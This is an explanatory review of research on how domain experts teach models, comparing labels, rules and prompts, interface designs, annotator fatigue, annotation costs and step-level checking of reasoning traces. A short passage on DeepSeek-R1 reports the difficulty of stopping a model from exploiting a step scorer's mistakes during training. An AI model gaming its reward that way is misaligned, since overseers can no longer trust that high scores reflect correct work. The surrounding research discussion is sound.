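In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), people expressed the same preferences through labels, rules and prompts. The 37 participants had no programming experience, and most were undergraduates. Each imagined being a YouTube creator whose videos about gun control had gone viral, then labelled 100 real comments "keep" or "remove". These labels were that participant's standard for testing filters. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of the 100 comments, but they often disagreed about which ones.

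They then spent 15 minutes on each method, in random order, working with other comments on the same videos.

With the labelling system, a participant marked more comments as "keep" or "remove". The software trained a small classifier on these labels, then showed the participant the comments whose classification was least certain.

With the rule system, participants listed words and phrases, and the software removed comments that contained any of them. Participants could also require a comment to contain a term from each of two lists, such as insults and political parties, and could add exceptions. The software suggested similar phrases and caught spelling variants.

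With the prompt system, participants described the unwanted comments in ordinary language and could add examples. GPT-4 then applied the description to each comment.

### Prompts found more of the unwanted comments

Precision (P) is the share of removed comments that the participant wanted to remove. Recall (R) is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. The F1 score combines them as 2PR / (P + R). The table shows how many percentage points higher prompts scored than the other methods. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

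| Time | Compared with | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Labels | +1.7 | +13.1* | +19.0* | +15.9* |
| 5 minutes | Rules | +2.1 | +3.1 | +27.7* | +15.5* |
| 10 minutes | Labels | +0.6 | +8.2 | +22.7* | +15.9* |
| 10 minutes | Rules | +1.1 | −1.6 | +27.0* | +13.3* |
| 15 minutes | Labels | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5* | +14.1* |
| 15 minutes | Rules | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2* | +10.5* |

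Prompts had the higher F1 score mainly because their recall was higher. They also produced a good filter sooner, reaching 95% of their highest F1 score within five minutes on average. Recall rose quickly for five minutes, more slowly for the next five, and then levelled off. Precision rose slightly in the first two minutes, then fell slightly and stopped changing.

Participants edited their prompts less over time but kept adding labels and keywords with the other methods. The rule system's recall rose throughout the 15 minutes, so prompts' lead over rules shrank. With both rules and prompts, participants mostly added new categories of unwanted comment, because making an existing category more specific took more thought. Adding categories catches more comments but doesn't make the filter more precise.

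The three methods had almost the same accuracy, which is the share of all comments that a filter handles correctly. Filters with the same accuracy can still have different F1 scores. Suppose that 35 of 100 comments are unwanted. One filter removes 28 comments and another removes 42, and half of each filter's removals are correct. Both filters make 35 mistakes, but recall is 40% for the first and 60% for the second, and their F1 scores are 0.44 and 0.55. The second filter misses fewer unwanted comments but removes more harmless ones. Some participants wanted that, while others would rather see an offensive comment than lose a legitimate one.

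Each method also ran on different software. GPT-4 had learned about insults and threats from a vast amount of text before anyone wrote a prompt, while the classifier in the labelling system was much simpler. The experiment therefore compares three complete systems and can't show that a description contains more information than 15 minutes of labels. A closer comparison would give GPT-4 the labelled comments as examples. Current models are much stronger than this version of GPT-4, so prompts might do better today.

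### The easiest method depended on the preference

Participants found labelling easiest when they had a feeling about what they disliked but could not clearly define it. They rated it less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other two methods. One participant trusted the algorithm to find a trend in the labels more than they trusted themselves to describe it.

Prompts were easiest for preferences that were clear and general, such as removing hate speech. One participant said that a rule might need a list of 1,000 words, while the language model could generalize from ten of them. People with such preferences found labelling tedious. A participant who wanted to remove calls for violence couldn't find enough of them to label, and another worried that the classifier would learn to remove comments containing the word "Texas" if it appeared in all the unwanted ones.

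Rules were the easiest way to filter out a specific topic or event. Someone distressed by news of a bombing could list the few words that identify it, whereas a language model might also remove comments about similar events.

No method was a clear favourite overall. People cared about ease and about how much abuse they had to read while building the filter. They reviewed an average of 133 comments with the labelling system, 127 with the rule system and 53 with the prompt system.

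Participants who couldn't improve their prompts any further often borrowed from the other methods. Some wrote prompts that just listed banned words, hoping that GPT-4 would catch misspellings without generalising further. Others pasted in comments that the filter had misclassified, and four people used more than five such examples. One participant pasted in an unwanted comment, but the filter still kept it.

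### How many labels is a sentence worth?

The labelling system had only about 130 labels to learn from, and an earlier experiment suggests how much the number of labels matters. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced BabbleLabble, a system in which people label a sentence and explain why. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether a news sentence suggests that two people are married. A typical explanation was "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2."

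A parser with 200 templates converts each explanation into several possible labelling functions, which are small programs that mark a sentence true or false, or abstain. Some are based on a misreading of the explanation. For instance, "right before" can mean "immediately before" or "to the right". The software discards any program that gives the wrong answer for the sentence the person was explaining, or the same answer for every sentence.

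The remaining programs then vote on thousands of unlabelled sentences. A statistical model estimates how reliable each program is from its agreements and conflicts with the others, and combines the votes into a probability for each sentence. An ordinary classifier trained on these probabilities can learn patterns that no explanation mentioned. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, for example, the phrase "could produce a" became one of its most important clues.

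Thirty explanations took about as long to collect as 60 labels. The table compares the two, with F1 scores out of 100.

| Task | Source of the explanations | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two people married? | Graduate students | 50.1 | 15.9 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Does this chemical cause this disease? | One person who translated existing programs into English | 42.3 | 32.6 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
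| Does this enzyme act on this protein? | Annotators with domain expertise | 47.3 | 42.1 | 150 to 300 |

Writing explanations was roughly 2.5 times faster than labelling for the protein task and 50 times faster for the marriage task. Hancock and colleagues describe explanations as 5 to 100 times faster, but those figures compare the number of explanations with the number of labels, and each explanation took twice as long as a label.

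The saving was smallest in the task with real domain experts. Explanations probably helped so much in the marriage task partly because only 8% of the sentences described a married couple, so 60 sentences chosen at random would include about five positive examples. Labels worked better than explanations once there were enough of them. The protein classifier scored 57.6 with 1,000 labels, ten points more than with 30 explanations.

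A person's reason for one case isn't necessarily the best rule for others. Hancock and colleagues changed one element in each program produced from a correctly parsed explanation, and 57% of the time they found a more accurate version. One explanation was that the word "husband" came right before the first person's name. The program that followed it exactly was 13.6% accurate, while a program that looked for the word before the second person's name was 66.2% accurate.

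In *CLUES*, Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava (2022) later trained a model to classify table rows from explanations instead of labels. On new tasks, it did up to 18% better, in relative terms, than a model that ignored the explanations.

### Biomedical researchers who wrote their own functions

Experts with programming skills can write labelling functions themselves. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, invited 15 biomedical researchers to a workshop and asked them to write functions in Python for the same marriage task. The workshop lasted seven hours, including instruction and two and a half hours of writing. For comparison, Ratner and colleagues simulated a full day of labelling with sets of 2,500 labels from crowd workers, at ten seconds per label.

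The participants' functions led to an average F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for the labels. Their scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, and Snorkel's creators reached 54.2 with their own functions. The journal version of *Snorkel* adds that participants wrote a median of ten functions, most of them very short. The best performer had strong programming skills and some experience of machine learning. The lowest scorers tended to write functions that covered too few negative cases, perhaps because it is easier to describe evidence that two people are married than evidence that they aren't.

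The participants were experts in biomedicine, but finding married couples in the news requires no biomedical knowledge. The study therefore measures how quickly researchers can learn to write labelling functions, but provides little evidence of how well those functions capture a specialist's knowledge.

A rule also saves time only if it covers many cases. A rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer, may apply to just one case. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. Writing almost ten criteria per conversation takes far more work than giving each conversation one label. The survey presents cost as the fundamental limitation of rubrics written by experts.

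### Five ways to justify a label

Experts often have to explain their knowledge to a data scientist, who then builds the model. For *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (2021), Park, Wang and colleagues interviewed four data scientists about this process. One could hardly get an hour a week of an expert's time. The researchers then built Ziva, an interface that selects a few representative texts for an expert to review. The expert sorts them into concepts, such as "the food is tasty", and justifies each text's label in one of five ways.

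Park and colleagues tested Ziva on restaurant reviews, with 12 people in a lab and 88 crowd workers standing in for experts. Seven data scientists then ranked the five kinds of justification by how useful they would be. Each first-place ranking earned five points, so the highest possible score was 35. The times were measured in the lab, where only three to five people used each method.

| Justification | Average completion time | Data scientists' score |
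|---|---|---|
| Highlight the words that support the label | 39 seconds | 12.5 |
| Shorten the text to the part that supports the label | 107 seconds | 17.5 |
| Edit the text until the label no longer fits | 107 seconds | 22.5 |
| Highlight words for each concept | 37 seconds | 22.5 |
| Highlight the topic and its description separately | 82 seconds | 30 |

Highlighting words for each concept was as fast as plain highlighting, and the data scientists found it more useful. They gave their highest score to separate highlights for the topic ("cake") and its description ("rich and moist"), which show how the parts of a concept appear in real sentences. Crowd workers who used plain highlighting felt more successful than those who shortened texts, but more stressed than those who used three of the other methods. Park and colleagues also call plain highlighting more mentally demanding, although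 the workers' ratings of mental demand didn't differ significantly.

The researchers built simple rule-based classifiers from the justifications of ten reviews. With plain highlighting, the classifier recognised 89% of positive reviews but only 3% of negative ones. People had highlighted general words of praise, such as "delicious", but specific complaints, such as "small quantities". With topics and descriptions marked separately, it recognised 25% of positive reviews and 11% of negative ones, and 72% of its positive classifications and 81% of its negative ones were correct. Park and colleagues value this more balanced performance as a starting point, but a classifier that misses most reviews still needs many more examples or rules. The data scientists suggested using the justifications to label more reviews automatically.

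### Criteria that experts leave unstated

A written rule may leave out some of what the expert has in mind. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) notes that instructors who grade written assignments often add private criteria to the public rubric because the public one is too general. So a model could follow the public rubric exactly and still grade differently from the instructor who wrote it.

Other criteria are written down but vague. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that several criteria for Estonian school essays require subjective interpretation, which makes them difficult for both human raters and software. Adding graded essays could show how raters interpret a criterion, but if the raters disagree, the model will learn from inconsistent examples.

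An expert can also use labels to work out her rule. In *Agile Deliberation* (2025), a person starts with a loose concept such as "healthy food" and labels images in several rounds while the software builds a written definition of what belongs, what doesn't and which cases are borderline. The definition helps the person label consistently and also serves as the prompt for a vision-language model. Each new label can reveal a case that the definition gets wrong.

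### Concepts the model has already learned

A short description works when the model can fill in what it leaves out. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants had trouble with concepts that depended on information GPT-4 lacked or on their own definitions. One wanted to remove irrelevant comments, but GPT-4 had no information about the video. Another couldn't get the filter to recognise what they considered obvious disinformation about Portland. GPT-4 also had difficulty separating mild insults from serious attacks. A specialist may have the same problem with a word that has a narrower meaning in her field. If a statistician asks for "significant" results, a model might return the ones that sound important.

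*Show or Tell?* (2020) compared people who taught a task by sending messages with people who taught it by demonstration. Messages conveyed more precise information when they worked, but demonstrations were more reliable when the teacher and learner couldn't see the same things. Many teachers who wrote messages named the most valuable objects immediately but mentioned the worthless ones late or never. An expert describing a rule may likewise leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention.

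Task difficulty also affects which method works better. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), artificial agents taught each other which objects to choose. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on harder ones. The agents had to invent their own language, so the result is only a rough guide to how an expert should teach a model that already understands English.

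Current language models can draft criteria, but these differ from what people write. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones, including those from HealthBench. Without examples, the models' rubrics were only moderately similar in meaning to the human ones. Giving the models randomly chosen human rubrics as examples increased the similarity a little, and giving them rubrics for similar questions increased it more. For this task, the examples supplied information that an instruction to write a rubric left out.

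### Errors found after the model is in use

A written rule is easy to change when someone finds a mistake. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two language models that label content according to a policy. The policy is part of each request, so revising it doesn't require retraining the models, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that a classifier trained on labels is fast and cheap to run, but usually needs retraining when the policy changes.

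Labelling can still be worth the effort. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labels do better than its open-weight safety models on complex tasks. Hancock and colleagues found the same pattern with much older software, although stronger models may need fewer labels, or none, to compete. None of these experiments had specialists teach a current language model the same concept from their own field once by describing a rule and once by labelling examples, so it is unknown when labels become the better choice for an expert.

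Being able to change a rule is useful only if the expert can find what is wrong with it. Wang and colleagues' participants understood the mistakes of their rule-based filters best, because the software showed which phrase had removed a comment. They couldn't always fix the problem, since the same word may be abusive in one comment and harmless in another. With prompts, they could see which description had removed a comment but not always why. One participant never found out why a prompt about harmful descriptions had removed "Jessica is the best". With labels, no single label was responsible for a mistake, and participants could only add more. But new labels can reflect a gradual change in someone's preferences that the person hasn't noticed.

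Turning labels into rules can expose mistakes in the labels. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes software that extracts written criteria from preference pairs. Its collection contains 1,024 criteria, averaging 15 words each. Of the 159 about computer code, 118 concern formatting, because the preferences often depended on how an answer presented its code rather than whether the program worked. A programmer reading the list could see this immediately and delete those criteria, but to find the same fault in the preference pairs, she would have to notice a pattern across many separate choices.

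## How much expert time does richer feedback take, and does its quality last?

An expert writes a rule once but gives most other feedback one item at a time, so a few extra seconds per item add up over several hundred items. She may also answer the last items less carefully than the first. Shahriari and colleagues measured both effects in their experiment with video descriptions, then trained models on the answers.

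### A hundred descriptions in half an hour

Half of the descriptions that participants checked were correct, 25% contained one error, 15% contained two, and 10% were completely wrong. Participants had 30 minutes to check up to 100 clips, so anyone who checked all 100 averaged at most 18 seconds per clip.

The analysis covers 136 people, each of whom used one feedback method throughout. Thirty-five answered yes or no, 31 selected the incorrect words, 35 replaced the incorrect words, and 35 used free text. The free-text group rewrote the description, which is closer to direct revision than to a comment explaining what was wrong.

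Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and free text took the longest, with no significant difference between them overall. Selecting words was slower than answering yes or no by a Cohen's d of 1.49, and free text was slower than yes or no by 4.79. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and 0.8 is usually considered large. Everyone got faster with practice, mostly after the first 25 clips.

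As a formula, the quality score for a description with n components is

Q = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

where δᵢ is 1 if the participant handled component i correctly, and otherwise 0. Suppose the description is that a person puts a pile of clothes on the floor, which has four components, but the video shows a blanket. A participant who changes the clothes to a blanket scores 4/4 = 1. One who also adds, correctly, that this happens in a kitchen scores 5/4 = 1.25. One who misses the error scores 3/4 = 0.75, but would score 0 if the only choice were yes or no.

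Free text scored significantly higher than each of the other methods (d between 0.59 and 0.83), which didn't differ significantly from one another. Part of this lead comes from the scoring, which gives credit for extra details.

The main analysis also left out the descriptions without errors. If every description had four components, a participant who approved every description without watching would score about 0.53 on average with any of the three richer methods and 0 with yes-or-no feedback. A participant who rejected every description would get a perfect score with yes-or-no feedback. Shahriari and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they included the error-free descriptions, but they advise readers to rely more on the trends over time than on the absolute scores.

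### The last 25 clips

Free text had the highest average score for the first 75 clips, but in the last 25 it scored below both selecting and replacing words. Its drop from the first quarter to the last was large (d = 2.03), while quality lasted better with the two methods that direct attention to individual words. By the last quarter, the people writing free text had also become faster than those replacing words. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that the free-text writers had grown tired or bored and were writing less.

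Fatigue is only one possible explanation. People may also have rushed when they saw that the session was nearly over. Some probably never reached the last quarter, since the statistical tests imply that about 30 of the 544 possible averages (136 people times four quarters) are missing. People who wrote long answers would have run out of time first, so the last quarter may overrepresent those who wrote short ones. However, the researchers had already excluded people with low average scores, which would hide some of the worst cases of fatigue.

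The participants were probably students, and they had no stake in the model. Shahriari and colleagues expect people who build or use a model to keep up their effort for longer, though not indefinitely. Specialist cases are also harder than the clips of people carrying laundry. The experiment is good evidence that the quality of free text can fall sharply within half an hour, but it doesn't show how long a radiologist's comments stay reliable.

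### Training models on the answers

In the second half of the study, the researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models to classify whether a description matched its video. They used 80 of the 100 clips for fine-tuning, 10 to monitor it and 10 for the test. They also tried using Llama 3, a language model, to rewrite the shorter kinds of feedback as full sentences before fine-tuning. The table shows test accuracy.

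| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, as given | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten | Video-LLaVA, as given | Video-LLaVA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes or no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

When feedback did not include rewriting, free text gave the best result for both models. Marking which words were wrong took longer than answering yes or no but worked no better. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that people may disagree about which words are wrong, which would make the markings noisier than yes-or-no answers.

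Ten test clips are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model judges nine of the ten correctly, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. The gap of six or seven points between free text and replaced words is equivalent to less than one clip. Some accuracies, such as 83.6%, aren't multiples of ten, so the test must have used several people's feedback on each clip. But thirty answers about one clip provide much less information about a model than one answer about each of thirty clips.

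### Watching the video or reading the verdict

A more serious problem is that the model received the person's feedback in its prompt, along with the video and the description, before being asked whether the information was accurate. In the yes-or-no condition, the model was told that a user had been asked whether the description was correct and had answered no. A model could repeat that answer and be as accurate as the person who gave it.

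The prompts for selected and replaced words also stated that the user had found the description inaccurate. With free text, the model could compare the two sentences and answer "no" if they differed, without looking at the video.

So the rise from 40% to 80% or 90% partly measures how well a model uses a human verdict in its prompt. The paper doesn't report a test with the feedback removed, which would show how much the model had learned, or one with the video removed, which would show how much it was copying the feedback.

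The baseline is strange too. Both models without feedback scored exactly 40% on a yes-or-no task, where guessing would be right about half the time. Always answering yes would give this score if four of the ten test descriptions were correct. Another model, trained only on correct descriptions, scored 100%, which the researchers take as proof that the task is feasible. But that training might also lead a model to always answer yes, which would score 100% if its test contained no wrong descriptions.

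The accuracies may still roughly indicate which kind of feedback a model can use when a person has already reviewed the case. They are poor evidence of how well the model would judge a new video on its own, which is usually what people buy training data for.

### Why rewriting helped corrections and ruined verdicts

Because free text was slow and its quality fell, the researchers tested whether people could give shorter feedback and leave the writing to Llama 3. This worked only when the feedback already contained the right answer. For example, if the description says a person carries bags of books up the stairs and the participant replaces "bags of books" with "paper towels", Llama 3 has enough information to write the correct sentence. For Video-LLaVA, this kind of correction raised accuracy from 68% to 82%, compared with 75% for free text, though the lead over free text is again less than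 one clip.

If the participant only answers no, Llama 3 receives no information about what is wrong. It also has no access to the video, so it might write that the person carries a suitcase. Shahriari and colleagues found that it often produced plausible but false sentences. Selected words identify the books as the error but don't supply the correction, paper towels.

Rewriting may also have done harm simply by removing a verdict the model could have copied. The original prompt included the user's answer of "no", while the rewritten prompt contained only a new sentence. This could explain part of Video-LLaVA's fall from 65% to 26%, but not why the same rewriting lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Video's score by only two points.

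In practice, an expert only needs to supply the missing fact, and software can handle the grammar. When a pharmacist changes "50 mg" to "5 mg", a language model has enough information to write a full sentence. If she only flags the dose, the software should pass on the flag unchanged.

### Marking the reason was the least popular task

Time is only part of the effort of giving feedback. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared four kinds of feedback with 144 online workers. Half worked with photographs and half with a simulated spacecraft that had to land between two flags. Those with photographs typed a one-word caption, gave a proposed caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two captions, or marked on a grid the parts of the image that best justified a caption.

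Marking took significantly longer than the other tasks. Participants also rated it the most mentally demanding, the most frustrating and the hardest to use, and ranked it last. The equivalent spacecraft task, selecting the best part of a flight, was also the slowest and least popular. These results matter for interfaces that ask experts to mark the evidence for an answer, because such marks can address the model's reason for that answer.

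The photograph task may have made marking look worse than it is, because the proposed captions came from a classifier that can be wrong, and no part of a photograph justifies a wrong caption. Participants also had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, and a slow reaction normally indicates a heavy mental load. With the photographs, they reacted fastest while marking, which could be a sign of a lighter load. Koppol and colleagues suggest instead that the longer task gave people more opportunities to respond.

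The researchers had expected feedback to become harder as the number of possible responses grew. But people were most confident in the captions they typed, even though they could use any word in the language. Someone who sees a dog can type "dog" without considering every other word. An expert may likewise find it easier to write the right diagnosis than to choose between two wrong ones.

Shahriari and colleagues cite this study as evidence that detailed feedback becomes less consistent over time. But participants answered only five questions of each kind, too few to measure such a decline.

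### Seconds for a point, minutes for an outline

Marks on images also differ greatly in the time they take. *What's the Point* (2015) reports that crowd workers needed a median of 2.4 seconds to click on the first object of a given kind in a photograph. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) gives times of 7 seconds for a box, 0.9 seconds for each further point and 79.2 seconds for a full outline. These times are for everyday objects, such as dogs and chairs, which anyone can recognise.

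The difference in time per photograph between drawing boxes and drawing outlines depends on how many objects the photograph contains and how long it takes to check which categories are present. *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2020) estimates these times for a collection with 20 categories of object. The average photograph contains 2.8 objects and lacks 18.5 of the categories, each of which takes one second to rule out. At 7 seconds per box and 79 seconds per outline, boxes take 18.5 + 2.8 × 7 = 38.1 seconds per photograph, and outlines take 18.5 + 2.8 × 79 = 239.7 seconds.

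When each mark takes less time, annotators can cover a wider variety of images. *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) calculates that about eight hours is enough to mark points on 1,325 photographs or draw outlines on 122. The paper's own method, trained on the points, did better than a standard network trained on the outlines. The two networks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from using points.

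Drawing an outline takes 11 times as long as drawing a box if someone has already found and named the object. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* adds 28.8 seconds for naming each object and 14.4 for finding it. With that time included, a box takes 50.2 seconds and an outline 122.4, only 2.4 times as long. The ratio is probably even smaller for specialist images, because a radiologist may spend minutes deciding whether a shadow is a tumour before she draws anything.

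### Outlining with AI help

Software now does much of the drawing. The user clicks or scribbles on a structure, a model proposes an outline, and the user corrects it with more clicks. Reen, Borkar and Mahapatra (2026), in *IMVS*, timed nine residents (doctors in specialist training) as they outlined structures in CT and MRI scans. Each scan is a stack of slices, and a structure may extend through dozens of them. The table gives minutes per scan.

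| Method | Liver tumours | Liver vessels | Total for one scan from each of eight collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 73.5 | 96.3 | 373.5 |
| By hand, copying and editing the previous outline | 47.6 | 61.9 | 240.9 |
| MedSAM, one slice at a time | 20.5 | 28.3 | 106.1 |
| nnInteractive, whole scan | 3.7 | 11.0 | 24.5 |
| IMVS, whole scan | 3.2 | 10.7 | 23.1 |

IMVS carries an accepted outline forward to the next slices, and the resident corrects it only when it drifts. Each correction retrains a small network that proposes the outlines for later slices, so the software repeats mistakes less often. When the researchers switched this retraining off, the average scan needed 18 corrections instead of 4.

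The researchers report that IMVS is 14.4 times as fast as copying and editing by hand. The totals in the table give a factor of about 10, because the winding liver vessels take so much of the time and IMVS helps least with them. Most of the saving comes from working on the whole scan at once, which nnInteractive also does. The manuscript had not been peer reviewed. The residents stopped when an outline looked satisfactory to them, and someone shown a plausible outline may accept a border that she would have drawn differently.

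Comparisons like this also depend on the order in which the methods are used. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that in an earlier test of MedSAM, two radiologists outlined ten adrenal tumours by hand, then outlined the same tumours with the model a week later. They may have been faster with the model partly because they had already seen the cases.

AI help doesn't always save experts time. In *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation*, Dong, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked five people to outline lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on single slices. A radiologist with 12 years of experience took an average of 14.5 seconds by hand and 15.0 with the model. A medical student's average fell from 25.3 to 17.5 seconds, and three people without medical training also saved about 30% of their time after a 90-minute lesson. The paper's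 abstract claims time savings for medical annotators in general, which the radiologist's result doesn't support.

The outlines did improve for everyone. Dong and colleagues measured them with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. Compared with drawing by hand, using the model raised the score by 1.4 percentage points for the radiologist, 1.2 for the student and 3.8 for people without medical training, who then did about as well as the student had done by hand. People without medical training failed most often on hazy nodules that look like healthy lung, so a project could leave the clear cases to them and give the hazy ones to the radiologist.

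The two studies are compatible because a skilled radiologist can trace a small spot in the time it takes to click on it and check the result, but tracing a liver through dozens of slices takes longer.

### What one usable answer costs

Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, argue that time alone doesn't measure the full burden of teaching a model and that researchers lack a common measure. Ratings of mental effort vary greatly from person to person, so they don't provide one.

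For a project with a budget, a simple formula covers the main expenses:

C = (w × t + v + k) / u

C is the cost of one usable answer, w is the expert's hourly pay, and t is the time per answer in hours. Converting an answer into training data costs v, checking it costs k, and u is the share of answers that are usable. Mental effort affects C through t and u, because a tired expert takes longer or gives fewer usable answers.

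The table compares a short comment, which an engineer has to convert and check, with an edit the expert makes herself. All the figures are invented.

| | Comment | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Conversion and checking | $0.60 | $0.05 |
| Usable share | 80% | 95% |
| Cost per usable answer at $36 an hour | $1.00 | $0.68 |
| Cost per usable answer at $180 an hour | $2.00 | $3.21 |

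The edit takes three times as long as the comment but avoids the engineer's work, so it is cheaper at the lower rate. The comment is cheaper at the higher rate, and the two cost the same at about $66 an hour.

This assumes that someone paid less than the expert can check the converted comment. If an engineer can't tell whether the software interpreted a cardiologist's comment correctly, the cardiologist has to check it herself. If that takes her another 40 seconds, the comment takes as much of her time as the edit, and the edit costs less at both rates.

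### When a slower method pays for itself

A usable edit may also teach a model more than a usable comment. Let G be the number of usable quick answers that one usable slow answer can replace. The slower method is worth paying for if

C_slow < G × C_quick

When the expert's pay is the main expense and both methods give the same share of usable answers, this simplifies to G > t_slow / t_quick. The designers spent 207 seconds on a revision and 12 on a ranking, so one revision would have to be worth more than 17 rankings.

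The expert has to read the case whichever way she answers, and this changes the result considerably. If reading takes R seconds and answering takes a further a seconds, the condition becomes

G > (R + a_slow) / (R + a_quick)

Suppose a yes or no takes 2 seconds and a correction takes 20. If a clip takes 10 seconds to watch, a correction is the better use of an expert's time only if it is worth more than 30 / 12 = 2.5 yes or no answers. If a patient record takes five minutes to read, a correction only has to be worth more than 320 / 302, or about 1.06 answers. Once a specialist has read a long record, asking her only for a yes or no wastes most of what the project has paid for. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators were in a similar position, and needed only 9% longer to add highlights and reasons to a choice between two long responses.

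G is hard to measure because doing so requires training one model on an hour of quick answers and another on an hour of slow ones, then testing both on new cases with no feedback in the prompt. Shahriari and colleagues trained every model on the same 80 clips, so the slower methods used more human time, and the models' accuracies don't give a value for G.

### Noticing when quality falls

The usable share u can change during a session, and speed is a misleading sign of it. Suppose an expert initially takes 20 seconds per comment and 90% of her comments are usable, so each usable comment takes 22 seconds. An hour later she takes 12 seconds per comment, but half of the comments are too vague to use, so each usable comment takes 24 seconds. A manager who tracks only her speed would see 67% more comments per hour and wrongly conclude that she had become more efficient.

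One way to track u is to include cases with known answers. *What's the Point* hid 10 such photographs in every task of 50 and required workers to get at least eight right. Only the other 40 produced new data, which raised the cost per newly labeled photograph by 25%. The extra cost is small for crowd workers but large for surgeons, who may also disagree about the known answers. The known cases have to be spread over the whole session, since a test at the start would have missed the drop in free text after the 75th clip.

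If quality falls, the expert can stop or switch to an easier method. Shahriari and colleagues recommend free text for early exploration and word-by-word correction for longer work. Each of their participants used only one method, so nobody knows whether switching after 75 clips would have maintained quality or whether people would have been just as careless with the new method.

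## Can experts check a model's reasoning, and which interfaces help?

Cases with known answers can show that an expert is tired or a model is weak, but they test only the answers. A model can reach the right answer for a bad reason, as the bird classifier did when it relied on the lake.

### A right answer from a wrong step

Suppose a test for a disease is positive in 90% of people who have it and in 10% of people who don't. Half of the patients referred to a clinic have the disease. A doctor there asks a language model how likely a patient with a positive result is to have the disease. The model's reasoning is that the test detects 90% of cases, so 90% of people with a positive result must have the disease.

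The model's answer is right, but its reasoning uses the share of sick people who test positive in place of the share of people testing positive who are sick. The two are equal here only because half of the patients are sick and the test makes both kinds of error equally often. In a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, the two shares would be very different, so the same reasoning would give a wrong answer.

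| For every 1,000 people tested | Clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 500 | 10 |
| Have the disease and test positive | 450 | 9 |
| Don't have the disease but test positive | 50 | 99 |
| Chance that a person with a positive result is sick | 90% | 8.3% |
| The model's answer | 90% | 90% |

A doctor who checked only the first answer would approve it and have no warning that the second overstates the risk almost elevenfold. To find the fault, she has to read the model's reasoning trace, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer.

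### Labelling individual steps

An expert could label each step of a model's reasoning trace as right or wrong. Engineers can use many such labels to train a second model to estimate the probability that a step is right. They train it with the same loss as an image classifier, with "right" and "wrong" as the two classes.

One way to score a whole solution is to multiply the scores of its steps. If the faulty solution has three steps that score 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95, its total is 0.09. Another solution that counts the patients correctly in four steps might score 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.87. Both give 90% as the final answer, so the step scores can separate them where a label for the final answer couldn't. Multiplication also penalises longer solutions. Twenty steps that each score 0.97 give a total of 0.54, while five give 0.86.

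*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested step labels on competition mathematics. Annotators labelled about 800,000 steps. For each test problem, a scoring model picked one of many solutions. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on whether final answers were right.

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to automate the labeling. A common method has a language model continue from a given step several times, then scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This measures whether the step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is true. In the clinic example, every continuation from the faulty step would probably end with 90%, so the step would get a perfect score.

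*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried scoring individual steps while developing its reasoning model, but gave it up. Steps are hard to define outside mathematics and hard to label well in large numbers, and it is hard to stop the model from exploiting the scorer's mistakes during training. DeepSeek instead relied largely on rewards for correct final answers. Such a reward would give full credit to the faulty solution in the clinic example.

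### What it costs a specialist to check a trace

Checking a step in a specialist field can mean looking up facts as well as following an argument. In *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture*, Zaremehrjerdi, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) had ten advanced graduate students in agronomy review 200 questions and answers about farming, along with reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. The reviewers judged each question, trace and answer separately and explained their judgements in comments, with links to scientific literature or farm advice. They were not allowed to use AI, and they met regularly to discuss unclear cases.

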